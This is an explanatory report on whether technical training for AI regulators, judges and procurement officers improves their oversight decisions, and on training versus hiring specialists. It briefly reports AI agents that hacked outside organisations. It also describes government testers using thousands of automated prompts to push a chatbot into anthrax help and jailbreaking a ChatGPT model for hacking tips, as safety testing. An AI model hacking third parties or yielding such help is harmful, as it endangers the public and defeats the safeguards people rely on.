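# Does technical training for regulators and officials improve AI oversight decisions?

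## What AI oversight decisions are and how their quality can be measured

AI oversight is the work governments do to decide which artificial-intelligence systems people may build, sell and use, and on what conditions. It consists of individual oversight decisions, such as when an official approves or blocks a system, a ministry buys one, an agency opens an investigation or imposes a fine, or a judge admits a system's output in court. Many of the people who make these decisions are generalists, who settle technical matters without the professional technical experience of a specialist such as a machine-learning engineer. Governments have begun to offer them technical training, meaning courses that help people already in post understand the subject without becoming specialists.

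Technical training may raise officials' knowledge, change their decisions, and make those decisions better, but evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the next.

### Who decides

Regulatory staff have the widest choice of actions. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models before release, restrict access to them, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A smaller decision in Utah better illustrates the work. In autumn 2026, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy let a company called Nolla Health run an AI that writes initial prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, checks decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then reviews a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI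 pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company twelve months of relief from specified rules, requires it to follow the safety protocol it proposed, and bars it from disclaiming liability for medical harm. The agreement expressly does not endorse or approve the technology, but somebody in the Office still had to judge whether 100 patients were enough before the physician stopped approving each prescription in advance.

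Judges make AI oversight decisions when AI output is presented in court. At Gabriel Horcasitas's 2025 sentencing in Arizona for the manslaughter of Christopher Pelkey, Pelkey's sister played a video in which an AI likeness of her brother forgave his killer in words she had written. The judge said he loved the video and imposed the maximum sentence of ten and a half years. In 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals ordered a new sentencing because the video was not reliable, according to CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video*.

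Procurement officers decide which AI tools the state itself uses. In Britain, AI tools in the probation service have summarised more than 150,000 meetings, according to the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (2026). A procurement officer considering such a tool has to decide whether to buy it and how many mistakes to tolerate in a summary that a probation officer may later rely on.

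Ministers and their counterparts make the rare, large decisions. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its most powerful systems. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with the order, which The Star's *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026) describes as a national security order. Digital Journal's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) describes the reaction.

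Legislators make decisions about whole classes of AI systems at once. For example, the EU's ban on AI "nudification", the making of sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

### Three kinds of training

Courses for regulators and officials differ considerably in what they teach. An awareness course explains what AI is and where government uses it. In 2025 the British civil service ran one for all its staff, called "AI for All", with four 15-minute modules. The organisers said they ran it because only 28% of civil servants felt confident using AI at work (Modern Civil Service, *One Big Thing AI for All is live*, 2025).

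Training in using AI tools teaches staff to do their own jobs with AI. The same British programme also covered this. Civil Service World's *All civil servants to get AI training* reports that the programme invited participants to try AI in their own work and make it part of their toolkit.

Training in assessing AI systems teaches people to judge whether a system does what its maker claims, how it fails and what test would reveal the failure. Of the three kinds of training, it is the most directly relevant to oversight and by far the rarest. Imperial College London's *From Theory to Practice* describes a close example, a nine-month fellowship for 20 civil servants that covered evaluation among other subjects. But the fellows were mainly concerned with how to adopt AI in public services, which is different from ruling on someone else's system.

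The difference matters because a course can achieve its own aims without affecting oversight. A tax official who learns to draft letters faster with a chatbot has not learned how to read a developer's safety tests. Other programmes turn staff into engineers. Britain's AI Accelerator, which had 49 graduates in its first year according to *One year of the AI Accelerator* (2026), trains specialists, so its results are limited evidence of how a course affects generalists.

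### From attendance to less harm

A course can reduce harm from AI only if every step in a sequence succeeds. Officials must attend, learn something, and then decide some case differently than they would have before. The new decision must also be better than the old one would have been, and it must lead to less harm.

Professional training evaluators use a similar scale, Kirkpatrick's four levels. *Updating the Four Levels for the New World*, from the Association for Talent Development (ATD), a trade body for trainers, defines them. Level 1, reaction, is how favourably participants respond to the course. Level 2, learning, is how far they acquire the intended knowledge, skills and attitudes. Level 3, behaviour, is how far they apply what they learned on the job. Level 4, results, is how far the intended outcomes occur.

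| Link in the chain | What would show it | Kirkpatrick level |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Registrations, completions | None; level 1 records whether those who came liked it |
| Knowledge | A test before and after | 2, learning |
| Changed decision | Officials decide like cases differently | 3, behaviour |
| Better decision | They are right more often | None of its own |
| Less harm | AI systems injure fewer people | 4, results |

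The empty cell in the fourth row is a real gap, because an official who applies a course's lesson to every file, including those it does not fit, still does well at level 3.

Most evaluations stop at level 2, before that problem can arise. *Training Professionals' Usage and Understanding of Kirkpatrick's Level 3 and Level 4* reports that organisations do not often evaluate behaviour (level 3) or results (level 4), although trainers have long accepted that they should. A survey by ATD also found little use of level 4. Training magazine's *Maximizing Training Effectiveness* puts American spending on employee training in 2024 at $98 billion and reports that organisations struggle to measure levels 3 and 4. This is partly because a quiz takes ten minutes on the last afternoon of a course, whereas decisions come months later and nobody has marked them right or wrong.

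The British programme is typical in this respect. The aims of its 2023 round, on data skills, covered every step of the chain, up to better outcomes in public services. But according to *Evaluating One Big Thing 2023*, the aim of a "measurable uplift" covered only awareness, confidence, knowledge and understanding. *OBT2024 Evaluation* used case studies and surveys before and after the following year's course, on innovation, and concluded that the effect was generally positive. Case studies can give some evidence of behaviour, but they cannot show how often participants changed nothing, since people with nothing to report have no reason to write one.

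### Stand-ins for a good decision

Researchers who want to get past level 2 need to measure decision quality, but they usually can't observe it directly. If a regulator blocks an AI system, nobody finds out whether it would have done damage. Researchers therefore use proxies, or measurable stand-ins, of which four are common.

The rate of appeal is the easiest measure of quality to collect, and researchers have used it to compare antitrust judges with and without training in economics. The rationale is that a sound decision should give the loser few grounds for appeal. But losers also consider the cost of a lawyer and the size of the stakes, and some people harmed by a decision have no right to appeal. A company has reason to appeal when a regulator rejects its product but not when the regulator wrongly approves it, so an official who approves everything may have no decisions appealed.

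A reversal may show only that the procedure was faulty, although it seems firmer evidence than an appeal because a higher authority has reviewed the case and found fault. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that the appeal judges in the Arizona case held that the video "does not reflect actual events" and had made the sentencing fundamentally unfair. They left the conviction in place, and the same judge will pass sentence again. If he again imposes ten and a half years, the reversal will have identified a fault in procedure but provided almost no evidence about whether the term was right. Reversals also come only from cases that somebody appealed, so measuring quality by them has every fault of using the appeal rate.

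Researchers have measured drug inspectors' performance by counting the violations they find. This count rises when inspectors get better at detecting violations, but it rises just as readily when they become stricter, make more visits or choose easier targets. It also falls when firms start following the rules, even though compliance is the purpose of inspection.

Measuring officials' distance from an expert benchmark avoids some of these problems. Researchers give officials and a panel of experts the same cases and measure how far the officials' rulings are from the experts'. The measure is only as good as the experts' judgment. OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025) reports that when the Pelkey video was new, an expert on AI in the courts saw no major legal or ethical issue in it. A study using that expert as its benchmark would have marked the judge right, whereas a study of reversals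 would have marked him wrong. If the experts and the course's teachers come from the same circle, officials can also move closer to the benchmark simply by adopting their teachers' opinions.

Counting harm directly instead of using proxies does not solve the problem either. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU a day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge a law, but if the sites are still up in a year, the likely cause will be weak enforcement rather than legislators' lack of training on image generators.

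### Stricter or sharper

Several of these proxies do not distinguish between two ways an official can change. The official may change their threshold, which is how much evidence of a problem they need before acting. They may also change in discrimination, which in signal detection theory means the ability to tell bad cases from good ones. The invented example below shows the difference.

Take 100 AI systems, of which 20 are unsafe. Before any training an official blocks 10 of the unsafe ones and 16 of the 80 safe ones. After course A the official blocks 14 unsafe and 32 safe; after course B, 14 unsafe and 16 safe. The hit rate is the share of unsafe systems that the official blocks, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe ones. The standard measure of discrimination is

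d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A rate of 50% gives zero, a higher rate gives a positive number and a lower one a negative number.

| | Before | After course A | After course B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 10/20 = 0.50 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| False alarm rate | 16/80 = 0.20 | 32/80 = 0.40 | 16/80 = 0.20 |
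| Calculation | 0 − (−0.842) | 0.524 − (−0.253) | 0.524 − (−0.842) |
| d' | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.37 |

Suppose each system gives the official an impression of danger, stronger on average for unsafe systems, and the official blocks any system whose impression is above a threshold. Then d' is the distance between the average unsafe system and the average safe one. Before training, the threshold was 0.84 standard deviations above the average safe system. Course A lowered it to 0.25 and left the two groups about as hard to tell apart as before. Course B left the threshold where it was and moved the groups further apart, so only course B improved discrimination.

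An evaluator who counted unsafe systems caught would rate the two courses equally, but one who counted all systems blocked would prefer course A, with 46 blocked compared with 30 for the other course.

Course A may still have been worthwhile. It led officials to catch four more unsafe systems and block 16 more safe ones, which is a good trade if letting one unsafe system through does more harm than four wrongful refusals. The old threshold may have been too lax. But a one-page instruction to be stricter would have had the same effect without any technical training.

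Real studies are also harder than this example suggests, for two reasons. First, the example assumes that somebody knows which 20 systems are unsafe. To have that knowledge in a real study, researchers who want to calculate d' usually have to build test cases with known answers. Second, 20 unsafe systems is a small sample. Even if an official's skill had not changed, the number of unsafe systems they caught would differ by four or more between two such batches about a quarter of the time, so a study needs many officials or many cases.

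### Comparing the trained with the untrained

Even a perfect measure of quality would not show whether the course caused the change. Comparing staff who took a course with staff who did not is unreliable because volunteers tend to be more interested in the subject, may already know more about it, and have managers who can spare them for the day. Their decisions might have been better even without the course. This is a significant concern for the British courses, since *OBT2024 Evaluation* reports that 39.2% of eligible staff completed the 2024 one. Surveying the same people before and after a course removes the difference between volunteers and others, but it counts the effects of anything else that happened in the meantime, such as a new guideline or a scandal in the news, as effects of the course.

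A randomised trial deals with both problems. Researchers assign people by lottery to the course or a comparison group, so with enough people the two groups start out alike, even in things nobody measured. An agency with more applicants than places can run a trial at little cost by drawing names and teaching the rest the following year. Researchers should then compare everyone who won a place with everyone who didn't, whether or not they attended, because counting only those who attended would again select for keener people.

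Where a lottery is impossible, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a trained group with the change in a group that was untrained over the same period. For example, if trained officials go from catching 50% of unsafe systems to 70%, while untrained colleagues in another office go from 45% to 57%, the first group gained 20 points and the second 12, so the estimated effect of the course is 8 points. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that the trained group would also have gained 12 points without the course. That assumption is questionable whenever the trained office chose to go first.

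Neither design cures a bad measure. A flawless lottery that ends in a quiz is strong evidence about knowledge and no evidence about decisions.

### Four views on what to do

Some people who want better AI oversight would train the officials and judges who already make the decisions, because they will still be the ones deciding, whoever advises them. Others would have regulators hire specialists, because they think a course can't replace the experience of a career. A third group would borrow specialists through secondments (fixed-term loans of staff from another employer), fellowships, and advisory bodies of outside experts who do not make the decisions. A fourth group thinks governments should first fix something else, such as legal powers, budgets or incentives, because they don't believe a lack of knowledge is what holds oversight back.

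## The case for training the officials and judges who decide

The people who would train existing officials and judges start from the way the law distributes power. Their argument has three premises:

1. Generalists hold the legal power to make most AI oversight decisions.
2. Specialists are too few to take part in every one of those decisions.
3. An official who cannot question technical advice cannot use it.

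They conclude that governments should teach generalists enough about AI to question what engineers and companies tell them. More generally, Britain's Department for Business and Trade expects more skilled and experienced regulators to make more effective decisions. Its *Core Regulatory Skills Framework* (2026), which lists what regulatory staff should be able to do, is based on that expectation.

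### Legal power and actual work

Official guidance usually places responsibility on the person who decides, no matter who or what helped. In a contribution to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), World Bank staff describe a consensus among financial authorities in emerging economies. These authorities agree that supervisors, who oversee banks and other financial firms, must keep final authority over any decision they make with AI's help and must be able to explain it. The same reasoning applies to help from a human engineer, since an official who has to give reasons for a refusal needs to understand them. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) describes similar guidance, which reminds judges that they are accountable for all work they do with AI.

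Judges may soon have more of these decisions to make. In August 2025 the federal courts published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It came out of a debate about whether courts need authority to regulate opinion evidence from machine learning when no expert testifies about it. A judge in such a case would have no expert to question, so the judge's own understanding would matter more.

The official with the legal power to decide often relies on someone else's assessment of the evidence. A commissioner who signs a fine may have read only a four-page summary of a file that a caseworker spent three months building. If the caseworker misunderstood the company's safety tests, the caseworker was the one who needed the course. Supporters of training can reply that caseworkers should attend too, but a course is likely to become shorter and more general as it has to reach more people.

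### Too few specialists

Specialists are hard to find. In the Cambridge survey, 47% of the 130 authorities named AI talent as an obstacle to adopting AI themselves, and World Bank staff say that many African authorities find it particularly hard to attract and keep skilled people.

A shortage of specialists does not mean that generalists must fill the gap, because specialists don't need to attend every decision. One engineer can write a test for a hundred inspectors to apply, or see only the cases that the inspectors find difficult. Training also uses scarce staff time. Sending 400 case officers on a one-week course would take 400 weeks of work, or about nine years at 44 working weeks a year. For the same salary bill, the agency could employ four or five engineers for a year at twice an officer's pay. The course may still be better value, since officers can use what they remember for years,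 while the engineers would need paying again.

### Advice that an official cannot question

To illustrate the third premise, suppose a supplier tells a welfare office that its fraud detector is 95% accurate, meaning that it flags 95% of fraudulent claims and clears 95% of honest ones. If 200 of the office's 10,000 claims are fraudulent, the detector will flag 190 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, so 72% of the claimants it flags have done nothing wrong. An official who knows to ask how common fraud is can work this out in a few minutes, but one who doesn't may mistake 95% for the chance that a flagged claimant is guilty.

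However, people do use advice that they cannot question. Patients follow good medical advice they cannot test, because they can judge a doctor by qualifications and track record and get a second opinion. An official can do much the same by consulting two engineers who have no stake in the sale. A little training could do harm if it gave the official enough confidence to overrule an engineer who was right. The premise is most convincing when the only expert available works for the company under review, because the official then has no disinterested adviser.

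Even if all three premises are true, they establish only that officials need some technical understanding. The case for training also depends on whether a course can teach it in the time working officials can spare. Stergios Aidinlis disputes this in DRCF's *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation* (2026), an article for the forum through which Britain's digital regulators cooperate. One of its headings is "AI literacy is not a course, it is a culture". In interviews with people in government, regulators and companies, Aidinlis found that AI adoption succeeded mainly where leaders made using AI the default. Staff also needed a habit of raising risks early, which a workshop does not give them. This is a reasonable warning about one-off courses, but the evidence is mostly about organisations adopting AI. A regulator ruling on someone else's system has a different task,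 and may need technical knowledge that a course can teach.

### What regulators report that they lack

The most detailed evidence of need comes from finance. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. The centre asked what hindered them in monitoring the financial industry's use of AI, and they could give several answers. The table below shows some of these answers, and its last column combines the two groups.

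| Constraint on monitoring AI | Advanced economies (51) | Emerging and developing economies (79) | All (130) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited internal expertise or resources | 57% | 75% | 68% |
| Insufficient AI technical expertise | 41% | 62% | 54% |
| Insufficient tools, infrastructure or data standards | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| No clear mandate or legal authority | 22% | 29% | 26% |
| No major constraints | 20% | 15% | 17% |

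About twice as many authorities named technical expertise as named a missing mandate, which supports the case for training. It equally supports the case for hiring, because the authorities were not asked whether they wanted their present staff to know more or wanted different staff. The most common answer, "limited internal expertise or resources", is even vaguer, since an authority could choose it only because it was short of people.

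The survey also found that few authorities have basic information about AI in the firms they supervise. Of the 120 that answered, 24% collect data on how far firms have adopted AI, and 43% have no plans to start within two years. 18% track firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers. Only 5% collect data on discrimination or bias, although half of the regulators rank biased algorithms among the main risks.

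This is a serious gap, because an authority that doesn't know which banks use AI to decide on loans cannot sensibly choose which to inspect. But the gap is weak evidence for training. An authority needs some technical knowledge to write good questions about bias, but hardly any to ask banks whether they use AI at all. It does need the legal power to ask, and it has to decide to use that power.

In the same survey, 48% of regulators named lack of AI training as an obstacle to adopting AI, compared with 17% of financial firms. It was the regulators' most common answer, but an authority could give it because it wants staff to use a chatbot to summarise documents, even if it has no difficulty overseeing a bank's models. A better sign of what regulators want for oversight is that 79% named investment in supervisory tools, skills and test environments as a priority, as many as named clearer guidance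 on AI.

Supervisors gave similar answers in the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, which the Cambridge SupTech Lab and the company Digital Transformation Solutions published in December 2025. (SupTech is technology that supervisors use in their own work.) The survey covered 148 authorities in 105 countries, according to Lehtmets (2025), in *InsurTech4Good.com Weekly Newsletter*. Of these, 56% reported limited capacity to supervise technology-driven innovations and 54% reported too little capability to assess or oversee AI tools and models, according to an article by Fernández, Charnay and colleagues for the ratings company S&P Global. Staff of Digital Transformation Solutions helped write that article. The company owns a digital platform for governments, so it has some commercial interest in the finding that supervisors are falling behind.

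In each survey, 54% of authorities reported too little technical expertise. The surveys are not fully independent, since some authorities may have answered both. More importantly, both asked authorities to assess themselves, and nobody tested their staff. An authority may overstate a shortage to support a budget request, or understate one because staff who have never examined an AI model may not know what they would miss. The figures show that many financial regulators think they lack expertise, which is a good reason to offer help, but they do not show how many decisions go wrong as a result.

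Evidence about judges is thinner. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges, and 112 replied. Of the judges, 22.4% used AI tools weekly or daily, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that 45% said court administrators had not provided any AI training. With 112 replies, the sampling error on that 45% is about nine percentage points either way. The true figure could be further off, because most of the judges sampled did not reply and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

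### Two court orders withdrawn in 2025

In the summer of 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared using AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists the orders' errors, including misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case, and invented quotations attributed to defendants. These seem at first to be the kind of mistakes that training would prevent.

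The judges gave a different explanation. In New Jersey, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on a securities case, against chambers policy. The court issued the draft on 30 June before the usual review, and withdrew it after defence lawyers pointed out mistakes. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order, which the court issued on 20 July and replaced three days later. That draft had also skipped review, and Wingate (2025) called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

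Both judges responded by changing procedures. Neals had told staff orally not to use generative AI. He put that ban in writing and strengthened the review of draft opinions. Wingate now has a second clerk independently review every draft, and staff attach printed copies of all the cases it cites. A clerk who prints every case will notice an invented one without needing to know how a language model works.

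A course might still have led the intern and the clerk to check the drafts themselves, by teaching them how readily these tools invent quotations. The Administrative Office of the US Courts sent its interim guidance to all federal courts on 31 July, after both orders had gone out. The guidance, which is deliberately non-technical, recommends independently verifying everything AI produces and gives advice on AI education. Still, these failures came from using AI to prepare rulings, so they provide little evidence about training officials to assess AI systems, which is the training oversight needs most.

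### What the courses teach and what their organisers count

In 2022, the US Congress passed the AI Training Act, which requires AI training for the federal acquisition workforce, including the people who plan, buy and manage what agencies purchase. The training must explain how AI works, how government can use it, and what risks it poses, including discrimination and threats to privacy. The White House's Office of Management and Budget must measure participation and collect feedback, but the Act does not require anyone to test what participants learned or check what they bought afterwards.

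The resulting programme has grown well beyond procurement staff. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for the federal government, ran 21 sessions between 4 September and 29 October 2024. GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) reports that more than 14,000 people from nearly 200 government organisations registered, and that average satisfaction was 92%. An earlier GSA post with the same title (2024) reported over 12,000 registrations in September, up 41% on 2023. These figures show strong demand, but they cover only registrations and satisfaction, so they reach only level 1 of Kirkpatrick's scale.

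The content is more technical than the measures suggest. *AI Training*, from the CIO Council, which brings together federal chief information officers, describes sessions run with Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They cover types of algorithm, the technical basis of foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots), examples of harm caused by AI, and developers' techniques for reducing risk. A procurement officer could use all of this when questioning a supplier, but registration figures don't show whether any officer has done so.

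GSA's newer courses include quizzes. In *Mastering agentic AI systems*, about AI that carries out tasks in several steps, participants have to complete three short timed quizzes that appear unannounced in the meeting chat. The answers do not have to be correct, so the quizzes only show that participants are present. That is a sensible way to record attendance for a professional credit, but GSA could begin to measure learning with very little extra work by marking the answers.

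A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2025 would extend the programme. According to Congress.wiki's *AI Training Extension Act of 2025*, the bill would put GSA in charge and train more federal employees, including those in data and technology roles. The programme would then reach more people who assess or run AI systems, as well as those who buy them.

Britain's main course, the hour-long "AI for All", is much shorter. The case for running it relied on self-rated confidence, which is a poor guide to skill because someone can finish the course more confident but no better at spotting a flawed safety test.

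The Department for Business and Trade did better at defining what regulators need to learn. Its framework, published on 3 February 2026, sets out 20 skills at four levels, from awareness to expert. It lists "regulating emerging technologies" and "using artificial intelligence" as separate skills, which many courses blur together. Someone at the awareness level should recognise why new technologies are hard to regulate and understand the benefits and risks of AI for regulated sectors. However, the framework is a voluntary list of skills, not a course, and a regulator could adopt all of it without teaching anyone to read a model evaluation. Regulators may leave out skills that do not apply to them, and are meant to combine the list with their own technical frameworks.

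The best-known international course for judges is UNESCO's "AI and the Rule of Law", a free online course that opened in 2022. It introduces the use of AI in justice systems, bias in algorithms and the protection of human rights. These subjects are useful background, but an introduction to bias is much less than a judge needs to decide whether a particular risk score is reliable enough to admit as evidence.

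India offers training on a much larger scale. Its online platform for civil servants, iGOT Karmayogi, passed ten million registered users in 2025, and its many courses include some on AI. A government can therefore offer a course to millions of officials cheaply. But the figure counts accounts for the whole platform, so it doesn't measure how many officials have studied AI.

All these programmes are hard to evaluate because, outside research such as the trial of JudgeGPT, an AI assistant for judges, organisers have mostly measured attendance, satisfaction or confidence. The courses may still work, but these measures cannot distinguish an official who learned to ask about false alarms from one who played the video without watching it.

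### What the law requires

The AI literacy duty in the European Union's AI Act mainly covers those who make or use AI, not the officials who oversee them. From February 2025, Article 4 as first adopted required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and a deployer uses one in its work.

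Public bodies can be deployers too, so a tax office that used AI to select returns for audit had to see to the AI literacy of the staff operating the system. Article 4 did not impose this duty on an office merely because it investigated AI companies, and it did not prescribe a course or an examination. According to the DRCF article, literacy duties of this kind are a useful baseline but do not necessarily involve monitoring behaviour. Several of the people Aidinlis interviewed wanted a British duty that included such monitoring.

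In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to weaken Article 4 as part of its Digital Omnibus amendments. Companies would no longer have a direct duty to ensure AI literacy. Instead, the Commission and member states would encourage companies to promote it. The European Parliament and the member states negotiated changes to the proposal before the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, so the final text of Article 4, not the proposal, sets companies' current duties to their staff.

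Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 26 will require deployers of those systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This would cover, for example, a benefits officer who can override an AI system's recommendation, but only because the officer's employer uses the system.

Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires member states to give their national AI authorities enough permanently available staff whose expertise includes an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and computing, fundamental rights, and safety risks. A government can train people to meet this requirement or recruit people who already do. An hour of online modules will not give anyone an in-depth understanding of AI, and a government that has to staff an authority quickly may find it easier to recruit.

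## The case for hiring specialists into the regulator

Supporters of hiring specialists argue that some oversight work takes years of practice, such as testing a model, reading its code, or checking a safety case (a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to release). A regulator can't teach these skills in a week, they say, so it has to hire people who already have them.

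The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one such test. Four experts at Britain's AI Security Institute asked a chatbot for help in making anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. An official could learn in an afternoon that such attacks exist and ask a company whether it had tried them. But it takes much more experience to write the algorithm, or to judge whether a company that reports no successful attacks tried hard enough.

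The argument is weaker for work that involves understanding a technology without testing it. In *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies*, Hunt (2022) considers whether an economist or lawyer could understand the systems behind online advertising, and answers "Yes, absolutely". This is a notable concession from the founder of the data unit at Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). But he claims that people with a technical background work out the details faster and better. That advantage matters most when a regulator has a legal deadline or a developer is about to release a model.

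### Testing without the power to decide

The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside a British government department, tests leading models before and after release. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. (The New York Times' figure of roughly 100 employees probably leaves out non-technical staff.) The government has since promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

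The institute's specialists test models and advise, but they have no regulatory power to keep a model off the market, even though they have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. They also do not receive information about how companies train their top models. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

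Its clearest influence has been on companies. The institute's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. They share such findings with the developers, who try to fix the problem and report back, according to Xander Davies, who leads the testers. This is good evidence that specialists can find faults developers have missed. However, the company decides whether to fix a fault, and could decline if the fix was expensive or delayed a release.

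The American equivalent is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* lists its tasks, including making voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. CAISSI also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

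CAISSI's specialists also only test and advise. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing the most advanced systems before deployment, but neither Reuters nor ABC News names a government decision that one of the centre's tests changed. Tests may have influenced decisions in private, since some of the work concerns national security. Even so, CAISSI is much weaker public evidence for hiring specialists than the British institute, whose testers can point to repairs.

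### Specialists inside the enforcing authority

The European Commission's AI Office combines technical staff with legal power. It alone enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In 2026 it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models.

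Two units do most of this work, one covering compliance and the other the risks of the most advanced models. Together they had 71 people in August 2026, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 111. The research group Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

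The Office's specialists work alongside lawyers on decisions that the Commission can back with fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. The Office has also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the Office sent these after judging the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient.

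That is an actual oversight decision, and it required someone to judge what was missing from the documents. A lawyer can notice that a company has not sent a test report, but it takes technical experience to notice that the report describes the wrong test. The published accounts do not show which kind of gap the Office found, or whether engineers or lawyers found it, so the case is better evidence of what such an office can do than of what its specialists added.

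The CMA's data unit provides better evidence of what specialists add. The CMA, an established competition regulator, launched the unit in February 2019. By June 2022 it had almost 50 people, including data scientists, engineers, behavioural scientists and "technology insight" advisers, who explain how a technology works without necessarily writing code. They join case teams, draft questions to companies, analyse the answers and attend meetings. Hunt reports that they could sometimes tell during a meeting that a company was being technically misleading.

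One of the unit's analyses was for a study of online advertising that began in 2019. The CMA wanted to know how much better Google's search data was than Bing's. Both companies handed over a week of British searches after scrambling the text with a hash function, which turns the same search into the same code on both lists. The unit could then match the searches without reading them. Bing had seen 0.95% of the rarest 30% of Google's searches, while Google had seen over 30% of the rarest 30% of Bing's. The result led the case team to consider making Google share data on searches and clicks with competitors.

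The unit also changed what the CMA investigated. In a case about Meta's use of advertising data, the unit first assigned technology insight advisers, but they needed to know how Meta's algorithms worked. So it brought in a data scientist with years of machine learning experience, including at technology companies. According to Hunt, the case team then pursued important lines of inquiry that it would otherwise have missed.

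The unit's specialists advise but do not make the CMA's final decisions. In an in-depth merger investigation, for example, a separate inquiry group determines the outcome. Hunt had an obvious interest in presenting his own unit well, and he chose which cases to describe. But his account of the search analysis is convincing even without a comparison group, because lawyers and economists with no experience of handling terabytes of data could hardly have done that work. It is less certain that the Meta team would never have found those lines of inquiry without the specialists, and Hunt does not show that either case ended with a better decision.

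### What happened when drug inspectors specialised

Older regulators have assigned work by expertise for much longer. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reorganised its inspections so that inspectors concentrated on particular kinds of product. Warnings to dietary supplement makers then rose, according to The Rose Sheet's *Dietary Supplement Sector Warnings Jump With FDA 'Program Alignment'*. Some people in the industry had complained that inspectors unfamiliar with Part 111, the manufacturing rules for supplements, wrongly applied the rules for drugs or food. The Rose Sheet suggests that inspectors who knew Part 111 better may have found problems that others had missed.

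That explanation is plausible, but the rise in warnings does not prove that decisions improved. Suppose inspectors without specialist knowledge visit 200 factories and send 20 warnings, of which 12 are correct. Specialists then visit 200 similar factories and send 30 warnings. If 18 of the 30 are correct, the share of correct warnings is still 60%, and mistaken warnings rise from 8 to 12. If 27 are correct, the share rises to 90%, and mistaken warnings fall to 3.

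The number of warnings could also have risen for reasons unrelated to expertise, such as more visits. Better inspectors might even have sent fewer, because they would have stopped citing supplement makers under the wrong rules.

Even if the new inspectors were better, the FDA case would not clearly favour hiring over training. The inspectors' advantage was knowing a particular set of regulations, which a course can teach. The FDA gained that advantage by reassigning inspections, and an AI regulator could do the same by giving all its AI cases to the same few officers.

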